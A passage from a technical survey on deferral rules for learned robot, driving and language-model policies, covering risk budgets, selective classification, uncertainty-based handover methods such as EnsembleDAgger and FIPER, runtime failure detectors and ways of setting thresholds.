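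Some picks may also be worth more than others. The best ranking is then by expected risk divided by expected reward, provided that withheld cases carry no risk (Bai and Jin, 2026, *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*). Suppose a bottle takes the operator five minutes and any other item takes one. The risk per minute saved is 0.1% for boxes, 0.4% for bottles and 0.5% for bags, so bottles now come before bags. Within the same budget, the learner picks all the boxes, all the bottles and a third of the bags. It makes only 75% of the picks but saves 135 minutes per hundred items, against 130 under the earlier rule. Bai and Jin report that such reordering seems to be rare in real datasets, though it changed decisions in some of their simulations.

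### A fallback that can fail

Now suppose the operator drops 0.1% of each kind of item. Having the operator handle every item would then use a quarter of the budget, which leaves B = 0.3%. The score is now the learner's risk minus the operator's, which is 0 for boxes, 0.4% for bags, 1.9% for bottles and 9.9% for cables.

The boxes add no risk, because the learner is as reliable with them as the operator. The bags add 0.12%. The remaining 0.18% covers about 63% of the bottles, so the learner's share is about 89.5%. The coin toss drops to one third.

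Subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking, so in this example a rule based on the learner's risk alone would give the same order. The order can change when the fallback's risk varies. Suppose a cheap language model has a 40% chance of getting one query wrong, and an expensive model has a 38% chance. On another query, the chances are 10% and 1%. The first query is riskier for the cheap model, but switching to the expensive one reduces the risk by only 2 percentage points, compared with 9 on the second query. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the corresponding rule for cascades, which passes a query to the second model when doing so raises the probability of a correct answer by more than that model's cost.

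If the fallback is at least as safe as the learner everywhere and still fails more often than ε, no rule can meet the budget. Joshi and colleagues' fallback always satisfies the first condition because it takes the least risky action available, but a human operator may not. Suppose the operator dropped 0.5% of every kind of item. The operator alone would exceed the 0.4% budget, but the learner is safer with boxes. Giving the learner the boxes and bags, and the operator the rest, gives a failure rate of 0.3%. The remaining 0.1% lets the learner take some of the bottles too, which raises its share to about 87%. Meeting the budget becomes impossible only when the operator drops more than 1% of items.

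The exchange proof still works when some scores are negative. The best rule gives those cases to the learner first, since they raise its share and lower the risk.

### Chow's rule and selective classification

In 1970, Chow studied classifiers that can abstain from labelling an input. He assigned a penalty to each error and each abstention, and minimised the expected total. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for an abstention, the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of error exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. With c = 0.2, the classifier labels an input positive if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, labels it negative if that probability is below 0.2, and abstains in between.

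Chow's cost plays the same role as τ. In the first version of the picking example, a designer who set the cost of using the operator at 2% of the cost of a dropped item would get the same order and the same threshold. But the total cost would then be the same whoever picked the bottles, so the learner's share could be anything from 80% to 95%. A budget determines that share without requiring the designer to say how many dropped items an operator's minute is worth.

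*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes another result of Chow's, that the slope of the curve of errors against refusals equals the threshold. If the learner starts out making every pick, the first 5% of picks handed to the operator are cables, and each hundred handed over prevents ten expected drops. The next 15% are bottles, at two drops per hundred, followed by bags at half a drop and boxes at a tenth. The first handovers therefore prevent by far the most drops, and as the failure rate approaches zero, preventing each further drop takes more of the operator's time.

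All of this assumes the probabilities are exact. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data.

Selective classification replaces Chow's cost with a target risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measures a classifier by its coverage, the fraction of inputs that it answers, and its selective risk, the average loss on those inputs. The aim is to maximize coverage while keeping selective risk within the target. This problem resembles the one that Joshi and colleagues solve, because coverage is the learner's share, but it constrains a different probability.

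### Joint and conditional failure

Joshi and colleagues bound the probability that the whole system fails on a case. If the fallback never fails, this is the *joint* probability that the learner acts and fails. Selective classification, when each error counts as 1, bounds the *conditional* probability that the learner fails given that it acts. The two are linked by the learner's share:

P(learner acts and fails) = P(learner acts) × P(learner fails, given that it acts)

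A joint bound of 0.4% allows the learner to drop four items in 1,000 picks. If the learner makes 200 of those picks, four drops are a conditional failure rate of 2%. A conditional bound is therefore always at least as strict as a joint bound with the same value.

Suppose the designer of the picking robot bounds the conditional probability at 0.4% instead, again with an operator who never fails. Boxes make up half of all items and are 0.3 percentage points safer than the target, so they create a surplus of 0.15 points. Bags exceed the target by 0.1 points and use 0.03 points of the surplus. Bottles exceed it by 1.6 points, so the remaining 0.12 points cover only half of the bottles in the bin, or 7.5% of all items. The learner therefore handles 87.5% of all items.

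| Rule | Learner's share | P(acts and fails) | P(fails, given that it acts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner makes every pick | 100% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Coin toss | 40% | 0.40% | 1.00% |
| Only items with a risk of at most 0.4% | 50% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Best rule for a joint bound of 0.4% | 90% | 0.40% | 0.44% |
| Best rule for a conditional bound of 0.4% | 87.5% | 0.35% | 0.40% |

The coin toss meets the joint bound without making the learner any more reliable when it acts. It merely uses the learner less often.

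Both kinds of bound lead to a threshold rule. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove this for the conditional bound. Their rule accepts cases whose expected loss is below a threshold, rejects cases above it, and accepts cases exactly at it with a fixed probability. The threshold is never lower than the target, because safe cases offset riskier ones. They also show that the best rule has the same form under Chow's cost model and when the designer fixes the coverage and minimises the selective risk. A designer can therefore use one ranking of cases for all three problems and change only the cut-off.

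Bai and Jin study both bounds for any loss between 0 and 1, and call the joint version the marginal deployment risk. Their selective deployment risk is the average loss per accepted case in a batch, which comes close to the conditional probability when the batch is large and every loss is 0 or 1. They recommend the marginal risk when there is a fixed limit on total harm, and note that it allows a system to accept a few comparatively risky cases. The selective risk suits a designer who wants harm to stay proportional to the number of accepted cases. A warehouse that pays for each broken item can reasonably use the joint bound, but a patient whose treatment the learner chooses has more reason to care about the conditional one.

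The conditional probability is also harder to guarantee from data. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) says this is because it is a ratio with a random denominator. With a perfect fallback, removing items from the permitted set can raise the conditional risk but never the joint risk. For example, suppose a learner that picks boxes and bags drops 0.25% of the items it handles. If a poor risk score made the rule exclude the boxes, the learner would drop 0.5% of the items it still handled. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses the conditional probability for an image classifier that may abstain, so it has to estimate the error rate from only the images that pass the threshold.

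### When one action changes the next

The exchange proof swaps some cases for others and assumes the risk of every remaining case stays the same. This assumption holds for independent queries and roughly for items in a bin, but not for successive steps of a drive.

For example, an episode might have two steps, in which a car approaches a narrow bridge and then crosses it. Neither policy can fail during the approach, but the learner always leaves the car badly lined up, while the fallback lines it up well. From a bad position, the learner fails to cross 5% of the time and the fallback 2%. From a good position, the learner fails 0.5% of the time and the fallback never does. The budget is a 1% chance of failure per episode.

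| Approach | Crossing | Learner's share | P(failure in the episode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Learner | 100% | 5% |
| Learner | Fallback | 50% | 2% |
| Fallback | Learner | 50% | 0.5% |
| Fallback | Fallback | 0% | 0% |

The best deterministic rule uses the fallback for the approach and the learner for the crossing. A threshold on one-step risk can't produce this rule. The learner's one-step risk is zero during the approach, so any threshold that ever lets the learner act will let it make the approach. The episode's failure probability is then at least 2%, even if the fallback crosses the bridge. The only threshold rule within the budget never uses the learner. A threshold on the difference in one-step risk between the two policies doesn't help, because that difference is also zero during the approach.

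A better score would count every later failure that an action makes more likely. This is harder to compute, because the chance of a later failure depends on who acts later, which is not yet decided. The usual solution is to work backwards from the last step. Suppose each use of the fallback counts as much as a 1% chance of failure. From a bad position, the better choice is the fallback, with a total of 2% + 1% = 3%. From a good position, it is the learner, with a total of 0.5%. If the learner makes the approach, it leads to the bad position, so the total is 3%. If the fallback makes the approach, it leads to the good position, so the total is 1% + 0.5% = 1.5%. The fallback should therefore make the approach, even though the learner's approach carries no immediate risk.

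*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) makes this kind of comparison for treatment decisions. It calls rules that look only at the immediate outcome myopic. Its method compares the long-term results of handing over to the clinician now with those of waiting one more step, allowing for further handovers later. The method estimates from medical records how patients respond to treatment, draws many models that fit those records, and works backwards through each one. It hands over when the learner's choice is worse in more than a set fraction of the models, after subtracting a fixed penalty for using the clinician's time.

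That is still a threshold, and it can trigger a handover before any harm is visible. But it limits the probability that using the learner now is the worse choice, given the uncertainty left by the records. A setting of 5% does not directly limit how many patients come to harm. If both options are dangerous and the learner's is slightly better, the method keeps the learner in control.

In some sequences, a threshold on the current case's risk survives but has to move. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can send queries to a team of human experts with limited time. The queries are independent, but each one that the model passes on lengthens the queue. There is a cost for each wrong answer, for each expert review and for each round that a query waits. The best rule passes a query on when the model's chance of being right is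 below

1 − M/c

where c is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of adding one more query to the queue, including the delays it causes later. If a wrong answer costs 10 and M is 1, the experts should see every query on which the model is less than 90% likely to be right. If a backlog raises M to 4, the limit falls to 60%. M also depends on how much time remains, and when the queue is full the model has to answer everything itself.

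A threshold on risk is still the best rule because the model's answer to one query has no effect on later queries. Passing a query on does affect later ones, but the effect is the same whether the query was easy or hard, so the rule can compare the risk of the current answer with a single number set by the state of the queue. But when a car approaches a bridge, the learner's action changes what happens next, so the immediate risk of that action is not enough to decide who should drive.

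## Estimating risk from the policy's uncertainty

The best decision rule compares the learner's risk with the fallback's, but the designer of a robot or a car usually knows neither. Estimating the learner's risk directly would take many recorded failures, which are dangerous to produce and may not include every way the policy can fail. Most rules therefore apply the threshold to a stand-in for risk.

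Two common proxies for risk are the *discrepancy* between the learner's action and the expert's, and the learner's *doubt* about its own action, usually measured as the spread of several proposed actions. The first rules to use these proxies date from 2016 to 2018 and were applied during DAgger's data-collection rounds, in which the expert already supplies an action at every step.

### Distance from the expert's action

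SafeDAgger* uses discrepancy alone. At each step:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The expert supplies an action for the same state.
3. If the distance between the two is at most τ, the learner acts. Otherwise the expert acts.

Zhang and Cho's original SafeDAgger (2016) trains a second network to predict whether the learner will stray from the expert, so that the expert has to supply fewer actions. Menda and colleagues' version, SafeDAgger*, skips the prediction and compares the learner's and expert's actions directly.

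A small discrepancy can be a coincidence. Suppose a car is sliding towards a ditch and the expert would steer 10° to the left. The learner has no data from such a state but happens to output 9°, so the rule lets it act, although its next output could be almost anything. A fixed τ also allows as large an error beside the ditch as on an open road.

This rule saves a human expert no work, because the comparison needs the expert's action at every step. That is acceptable during training, but once the policy is in service, it is meant to reduce the expert's work.

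### Sampling the learner's action

DropoutDAgger, from 2017, adds a measure of doubt. *Dropout* is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. If the designer leaves it on after training, the same observation produces a slightly different action each time. The actions should lie close together where the network has plenty of data and spread out where it has little. The rule uses that spread as follows:

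1. Run the network N times on the current observation, with a different selection of units switched off each time.
2. Ask the expert for an action.
3. Calculate the fraction of the N actions that lie within τ of the expert's.
4. If the fraction is at least p, execute the average of the N actions. Otherwise execute the expert's action.

Menda and colleagues used τ = 0.3 and p = 0.6. If seven of ten samples lie within 0.3 of the expert's action, the fraction is 0.7 and the learner acts. If only five do, the expert acts.

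The learner's average action can match the expert's by luck, and the spread of its samples can show this. Suppose the action is a single number, the expert chooses 0, and the learner's samples are five at −0.5 and five at 0.5. Their average is 0, so a rule that compared only the average would let the learner act. DropoutDAgger leaves the expert in control because no sample is within 0.3 of the expert's action.

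The parameter p is the required fraction of samples near the expert's action, and how near an action must be to be safe varies from state to state. Setting p to 0.6 therefore does not mean that the learner's action is safe with a probability of 60%.

The fraction also depends on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses. Menda and colleagues switched off 5% of the units. At a rate of zero, all the samples are identical, so the fraction is always 0 or 1 and the rule becomes SafeDAgger*. If the threshold p is zero, the learner always acts, whatever the dropout rate.

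The executed action may not be close to the expert's. If six samples equal the expert's action of 0 and the other four are at 2, the fraction within the permitted distance is 0.6 and the learner is allowed to act. The system then executes the average, 0.8, which is more than twice the permitted distance from the expert's action.

Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If half of all possible samples lie within τ, there is a 38% chance that at least six of the ten do, in which case the learner acts when it should not. With 100 samples, the chance that at least 60 do falls to about 3%.

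### A separate limit on doubt

EnsembleDAgger replaces the single network with an *ensemble* of separately trained networks and applies separate limits to discrepancy and doubt:

1. Each network proposes an action. Compute the average and the variance of the proposals.
2. If the variance is above χ, the expert acts.
3. Otherwise, compare the average with the expert's action. If the squared distance is at most τ, the learner executes the average.
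4. If the squared distance is larger, the expert acts.

This version squares the distance, so a τ of 0.5 permits a distance of about 0.71. The τ values in the two papers are not comparable.

Suppose that χ = 0.05, τ = 0.5 and the expert's action is 1.3. If five networks output 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, their average is 1.0 and their variance is 0.004, which is below χ. The squared distance between their average and the expert's action is 0.09, which is below τ, so the learner acts. If the networks instead output −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average and the squared distance are the same, but the variance is 2, which is above χ, so the expert acts.

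If χ is very large, only the discrepancy test matters and the rule is again SafeDAgger*. If τ is very large, only the doubt test matters. Menda and colleagues add that the rule has to query the expert only when the doubt test passes, and present this as a way to reduce the expert's work. But the expert has to act when the doubt test fails, so a human expert works at every step unless the fallback is something simpler, such as stopping the robot.

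Menda and colleagues chose ensembles over dropout after a small test in which each method had to learn a wavy curve from eight points. The benchmark was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the data. Ensembles of ten networks looked more like the benchmark than a dropout network did, and the simplest ensemble needed 300 passes through the data, compared with 2,400 for dropout. To make the plots comparable, they rescaled each method's standard deviations to the same total. The test therefore compared where each method was more or less uncertain, but did not check whether the amount of uncertainty was right. A variance of 0.05 does not correspond to a fixed level of risk, and its meaning can differ between ensembles.

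### From unfamiliar states to danger

Menda and colleagues connect doubt to safety through a chain of assumptions:

1. Experts keep away from danger, so a state unlike those in their demonstrations is probably closer to failure.
2. Networks disagree more in unfamiliar states, so doubt indicates how close failure is.
3. Limiting the distance between the learner's action and the expert's limits the probability of failure.
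4. The limit should be tighter near a failure state.
5. The permitted discrepancy should therefore fall as doubt rises.

Elsewhere the paper describes the ideal limit as an increasing function of doubt, which contradicts the last step. The argument supports a decreasing limit, because an increasing one would give the learner the most freedom where it has the least data. A decreasing limit also fits the experiments of Menda and colleagues, who tried a limit inversely proportional to doubt, so that doubling the doubt would halve the permitted discrepancy. In their final rule, the limit is τ when doubt is at most χ, and the learner may not act when doubt is above χ. They preferred this step function to a smooth curve because τ and χ are easy to interpret.

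Menda and colleagues note an exception to the assumption that experts keep away from danger. In *bottleneck* states, the expert must often pass close to danger to reach the goal. For example, a car that crosses the same narrow bridge every day has plenty of data from the bridge, so doubt is low even right beside the parapet. The doubt test therefore passes where a small steering error does the most harm, and only τ limits the error. DAgger can create similar exceptions because each round adds states that the learner reached by mistake. Once the data include the expert's corrections from beside a wall, doubt is low there too.

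Unfamiliar states can also be harmless. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) ran three simulated tasks both under familiar conditions and after changes such as different block sizes.

| Task | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting two blocks into boxes | 89% | 57% |
| Stacking a block | 60% | 36% |
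| Pushing a T-shaped object into place | 40% | 29% |

The policy failed more often in unfamiliar conditions in all three tasks, so familiarity helps predict risk. But it also failed in 60% of the familiar runs on the pushing task, and it succeeded in more than half of the unfamiliar runs on the sorting task. A rule that called the fallback based on unfamiliarity alone would often have missed failures on the pushing task and called the fallback unnecessarily on the sorting task.

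A policy's uncertainty is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, measured uncertainty for a simulated car that had learned to drive in one town. The median scores averaged 0.788 in that town and 0.820 in a new one, a difference of only 4%. New weather raised the average by 3%. The medians varied much more with the manoeuvre, from 0.69 to 0.76 for following a road and from 0.85 to 0.95 for turning right. A single threshold on that score would therefore mostly separate right turns from road following. Networks can also agree on a wrong action in a state that none of their data cover, especially after conditions change.

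A limit on discrepancy helps only if the expert's action is safe and is the only sensible choice. Menda and colleagues assume that the expert mostly has one preferred action. Suppose an expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that picks the side the expert didn't choose has a large discrepancy but causes no danger, while the average of the two choices leads into the obstacle. The limit also applies to each step separately, so many small errors in the same direction can still move a car towards the verge.

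### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

In 2017, Menda and colleagues tested DropoutDAgger on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The combined system earned about as much reward as the expert alone, while the coin toss and SafeDAgger* earned less. The learner improved about as fast as under the other versions of DAgger. In the test with noisy range measurements, the car had to leave a room 100 metres across through a 20-metre exit. This time the combined system under SafeDAgger* earned as much reward as the expert, but its learner improved more slowly than DropoutDAgger's.

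These scores are average rewards over 50 episodes, not failure rates, and the thresholds came from a search over many combinations.

The 2018 experiments started with an inverted pendulum, which a motor must hold upright. Its state is only two numbers, angle and angular velocity, so Menda and colleagues could plot every state in which a rule let the learner act. The learner was an ensemble of ten networks. To compare doubt with discrepancy fairly, they adjusted χ and τ before each round until both rules let the learner act in the same fraction of a uniform grid of states. They increased that fraction steadily as the learner gained data.

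The doubt rule's permitted set lay close to the states in the training data. The discrepancy rule's permitted set was scattered, because an almost untrained network's output happened to match the expert's in some distant and often dangerous states. Under the doubt rule, the learner carried the pendulum to the edge of the region covered by its training data before the expert took over, so it collected useful new data and could soon balance the pendulum alone from many more starting positions. None of these runs entered a dangerous state. Under the discrepancy rule, the learner rarely got far from the expert's path and learned little more than it would have from behavioural cloning.

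Two rules that let the learner act in the same fraction of the grid's states can still give it very different fractions of the actions, because a pendulum spends most of its time in a few states.

HalfCheetah has too many dimensions for such a plot. Menda and colleagues used five networks there and kept each threshold fixed for seven rounds of training, with one run of at most 100 steps per round. They tried these settings:

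| Setting | χ (doubt) | τ (squared discrepancy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

They tested each χ alone, each τ alone and each pair together, and repeated every test 100 times. For the same loss of reward by the combined system, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Using both limits made the combined system more cautious and raised its reward, but the learner did slightly better than under the doubt rule alone only with χ = 0.05 and τ = 0.5.

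A further pendulum test came closest to measuring safety. A run counted as a failure if the pendulum reached a state from which the expert could no longer bring it upright. With χ = 0.001, the doubt rule had no failures in six rounds, each repeated 30 times. The discrepancy rule had failures with both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, though the stricter value led to fewer failures but slower learning.

The discrepancy rule also permitted a set of states many times larger, so part of the difference in failures could come from how much freedom each rule gave the learner. With only 30 independent runs, a rule with a 9% probability of failure per run would still have about a 6% chance of showing no failures. The rules are meant to satisfy a chance constraint, but they only limit disagreement, and neither paper estimates or bounds the probability of failure under a given limit.

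### Doubt without the expert

Cui and colleagues dropped the comparison with the expert altogether. Their rule runs a driving network 20 times with dropout and computes a score from four properties of the outputs:

score = (T × H × V + λS)²

H is the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible values. V is the fraction of outputs that differ from the most common value, S is their average distance from that value, and T is how much the distribution has changed since the previous step. The constant λ brings the two terms to a similar size. The rule adds up the scores over a short window, and the human takes over if the total exceeds a threshold. In simulated driving, the combined score predicted collisions and other infractions better than S alone.

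Twelve people then drove a simulated car for two hours in total under each of three arrangements. The infraction rate was 20.05% when a random rule gave the learner 40% of the control, 19.54% with random noise added to the human's steering, and 13.83% under the doubt rule. A learner trained on the doubt rule's data completed 61% of its trips in an unfamiliar town, compared with 44% for one trained on the random rule's data.

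Cui and colleagues set the three arrangements to require similar human effort but did not match the learner's share of control, so some of the reduction in infractions may come from how often the learner drove. Even so, the result shows that the policy's uncertainty alone can be useful when there is no expert action to compare against.

### Policies with several good actions

Variance in a policy's planned actions is a poor measure of its uncertainty when several different actions would work. Many current robot policies use *diffusion* or *flow matching*, which turn random noise into a planned sequence of actions. Given the same view of three blocks, such a policy may plan to pick up a different block each time, and every plan may succeed.

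Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. If half of the policy's sampled actions are at −1 and half are at +1, the variance is 1, even though every sample clearly goes to one side. Samples spread evenly from −1 to +1 would have a variance of only a third, but many of them would head for the obstacle, so a rule that treats low variance as low risk would rate the more dangerous policy as safer.

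Römer and colleagues use entropy instead. They divide the range of actions into bins and compute

entropy = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + …)

where p_i is the fraction of samples in bin i. With eight bins, the policy that chooses a side has an entropy of 1 bit and the evenly spread policy has 3 bits, so the order is now right.

Their method, FIPER, appeared in October 2025 and combines this action score with an observation score:

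1. For the observation score, a small network learns to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on data from successful runs. In unfamiliar situations the two outputs differ more, and the size of the difference is the score.
2. For the action score, the policy generates between 30 and 256 plans for the current observation. The score is the sum of their entropies at each future step.
3. Each score is added up over a window of recent steps.
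4. FIPER raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

Requiring both scores avoids an alarm when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation that it can handle, or when it hesitates briefly in a familiar one. Both scores can be computed without the expert's action.

EnsembleDAgger lets its learner act only if both tests pass, so one bad result is enough to call the expert. This rule is more cautious than FIPER's, which requires both results to be bad and so leaves the learner in control more often.

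### From alarms to a probability of failure

A detector's *detection rate* is the fraction of failed runs in which it raises an alarm, and its *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of successful runs in which it does. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) formally defines the false-alarm rate as the probability of an alarm before the time limit, given that the run succeeds. It also measures a detector's speed by the average time of the first alarm in failed runs.

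A chance constraint limits a different quantity, the probability that the learner fails and nothing stops it. If the fallback can always rescue a run after an alarm, that probability is

P(undetected failure) = P(learner fails) × (1 − detection rate)

A detector that catches 92% of failures leaves a failure rate of 0.8% if the learner alone fails in 10% of runs, but 4% if it fails in half of them.

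Römer and colleagues compared both ways of combining their scores, with three ways of setting the thresholds. The last two columns of this table apply their average detection and false-alarm rates to 1,000 runs, 100 of which the learner would fail on its own.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Undetected failures | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate for each time step | 91% | 35% | 9 | 406 |
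| Both scores are high | Band around the average run | 72% | 16% | 28 | 216 |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 41 | 176 |
| Either score is high | Separate for each time step | 100% | 95% | 0 | 955 |
| Either score is high | Band around the average run | 98% | 82% | 2 | 836 |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 7 | 606 |

A budget of 1% would rule out two of the six versions in this example. Of the remaining four, the version that requires both scores and sets a threshold for each time step interrupts the fewest runs, though it still interrupts two in five. A budget of 0.5% would leave only versions that interrupt more than 80% of runs.

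FIPER's results also varied widely between tasks. On average in the full comparison, it detected 92% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When a robot pushed a chair under a table, FIPER detected every failure and raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs, but this task had only 20 test runs. On the task with the T-shaped object, it detected 98% of failures but raised false alarms in 56% of successful runs. The observation score alone raised false alarms in 55% of successful runs on average, which is further evidence that unfamiliarity by itself is a weak sign of failure.

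FIPER's formal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calibration data contain no failed runs. With the constant threshold or the band, the probability of an alarm in a new successful run is at most a chosen δ, provided the run comes from the same conditions as the successful runs used for calibration. The separate thresholds for each time step, which gave the best overall results, do not have this guarantee.

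### Detectors for vision-language-action policies

A *vision-language-action* policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. These policies are large, and a detector that works on one may fail on another.

STAC detects failures by comparing a robot's successive plans. A robot often plans further ahead than it acts, so consecutive plans overlap in time, and a large change between them can indicate a failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that STAC detected 99% of the erratic failures of diffusion policies. Adding a second detector, a vision-language model that processes video of the robot, raised the detection rate for all failures to 100%, with false alarms in 13% of successful runs.

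Römer and colleagues got much worse results from STAC, with an average detection rate of 52% and only 9% on the sorting task. They explain that plans naturally change when a policy commits to one of several good options. If the threshold is set high enough to avoid flagging those changes, STAC can also miss real failures.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals that need less computation and raises an alarm if either is high. The first measures how far the policy's internal features are from those for its training data, allowing for how much the training features vary in each direction. The second compares the overlapping parts of two consecutive plans, as STAC does, but needs only one sample of each. It divides the difference by the robot's speed, because a given error matters more during slow, precise work.

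The detectors were tested on two policies, π0.5 and X-VLA. The score in this table measures how well a detector catches failures while avoiding false alarms, across all possible thresholds. A perfect score is 1. Each value is an average over four groups of simulated tasks.

| Detector | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| FIPER's action score alone | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Distance from the training data | 0.87 | 0.64 |
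| Change between plans | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| VLA-FAIL (the previous two combined) | 0.94 | 0.72 |

STAC was the best detector for one policy and the worst for the other, while VLA-FAIL was close to the best for both. On six real-world tasks, VLA-FAIL's scores ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. It can miss failures in which the robot behaves smoothly and consistently, for example when it stops early or ignores the instruction. Seligmann and colleagues state that neither their detector nor those they compared it with can formally guarantee safety.

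### The cost of each signal at run time

Repeated sampling improves an uncertainty estimate but takes time. Cui and colleagues' simulated car made about three decisions per second with 20 samples, partly because the simulator ran on the same computer. For vision-language-action policies, Seligmann and colleagues found that detectors that used 32 samples were too slow for real-time control, so they tested them on recorded runs. VLA-FAIL lengthened each decision from 136 to 139 milliseconds on X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds on π0.5. However, it needs about an hour of preparation on the training data, which the designer may not have if someone else trained the policy.

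| Method | Policy outputs per decision | Expert's action needed to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger* | 1 | Yes |
| DropoutDAgger | N samples | Yes |
| EnsembleDAgger | 1 from each network | Yes, if doubt is at most χ |
| Cui and colleagues' rule | 20 samples | No |
| FIPER | 30 to 256 plans | No |
| VLA-FAIL | 1 plan | No |

### When a clock works as well as a detector

A detector can score well simply because failed runs last longer. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on simulated robot tasks with a limit of 220 steps. All 262 failures were runs that reached the limit. The number of steps alone therefore separated failures from successes perfectly.

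One detector measures how long the robot's hand has gone without moving more than a centimetre between successive checks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.979 over complete runs but only 0.637 when limited to the early part of each run.

The same problem affects its detection rate. On one policy, the detector caught 87.9% of failures, but its alarms came at step 133 on average. Half of the successful runs had finished by step 97, so a robot still working at step 133 was already showing a strong sign of failure. On another policy, the detector caught only 51.9% of failures.

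Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs on validation data. On new data, one detector gave false alarms in 7.25% and 7.04% of successful runs for the two policies. A second, which measured disagreement between eight sampled actions, had a rate of 2.3%. A third type learned from the policy's internal features in both successful and failed runs. It ranked failures well, but it gave false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs on tasks not used to set its threshold.

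## Setting the threshold from interventions, past failures or a budget

To turn a score such as doubt into a decision rule, the designer must pick a threshold, and the right threshold varies widely. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) tuned EnsembleDAgger for three simulated robots and settled on doubt limits of 0.01 for balancing a double pendulum, 0.03 for an arm that pushes a cylinder and 0.1 for a hopping leg. Even two policies trained for the same job can need different thresholds. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) sets a separate threshold for each trained ensemble because their uncertainty scores are not on a common scale.

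Designers choose the threshold by trial and error, from records of human takeovers, from known failures or from a limit on the expert's time. These methods control different quantities, and none directly controls the probability of failure.

### Grid search

The simplest method is to try several values and keep the one that works best. Menda and colleagues chose their five pairs of limits for HalfCheetah so that the doubt test and the discrepancy test would block the learner about equally often in the first round. Firouzkouhi and colleagues instead started from settings at which the learner almost never asked the expert for help, and kept the lowest one at which most training runs reached the expert's level.

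A grid search controls whatever the designer measures in the trial runs, and both cases used a measure based on average reward. A designer could count failures instead, but that takes many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that one setting fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 runs without a failure.

With fewer runs, luck can determine which setting looks best. Suppose a designer tries 25 settings 30 times each, and every setting has a true failure rate of 5%. About five of them will show no failures and so look safe.

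### Matching the size of the permitted set

For the inverted pendulum, Menda and colleagues used bisection to find the thresholds that gave each rule a permitted set of the chosen size. For doubt, it works like this:

1. Lay a grid over the possible states and calculate the learner's doubt at each point.
2. Start with one threshold that is too low and one that is too high, and try the value halfway between them.
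3. Count the grid points that this value permits. If there are too many, it becomes the new upper limit. If there are too few, it becomes the new lower limit.
4. Repeat until the fraction is close enough to the target.

Each repetition halves the remaining interval, so 20 of them narrow it to about a millionth of its original width.

This method controls the size of the permitted set. It was a fair way to compare two rules, but size is a poor measure of safety. A set covering 20% of the grid could lie around the upright position or around states from which the expert cannot recover.

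The method also becomes impractical when there are many state variables. A grid with 100 values for each of the pendulum's two variables has 10,000 points. HalfCheetah has 18 observed variables, so even ten values for each would give 10¹⁸ points. Menda and colleagues add that the search is impractical when the expert's actions are partly random. If the expert is human, the discrepancy rule would require them to answer at every grid point.

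### Averaging doubt at human takeovers

HG-DAgger, from 2018, bases the threshold on the learner's doubt, recorded whenever a human driver takes over during training. Kelly and colleagues calculate doubt from an ensemble that outputs a steering angle and a speed. They square the variance of each output, add the squares and take the square root.

After training, Kelly and colleagues set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of the takeover records. Those takeovers come from the versions of the policy that most resemble the finished one. They contrast this with an earlier method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, which used three times the average distance between neighbouring points in the dataset.

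Suppose a driver took over 40 times, and the learner's doubt at the last ten takeovers was 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08. The average is 0.05, so the permitted set contains every state in which the learner's doubt is at most 0.05.

Kelly and colleagues tested such a threshold on a simulated two-lane road, where the learner had to weave between stationary cars. They started the trained learner from states inside and outside the permitted set, with similar ranges of position, heading and speed.

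| Starting state | Collisions per 1,000 m | Road departures per 1,000 m | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the permitted set | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.63 s |
| Outside the permitted set | 7.533 | 12.092 | 3.74 s |

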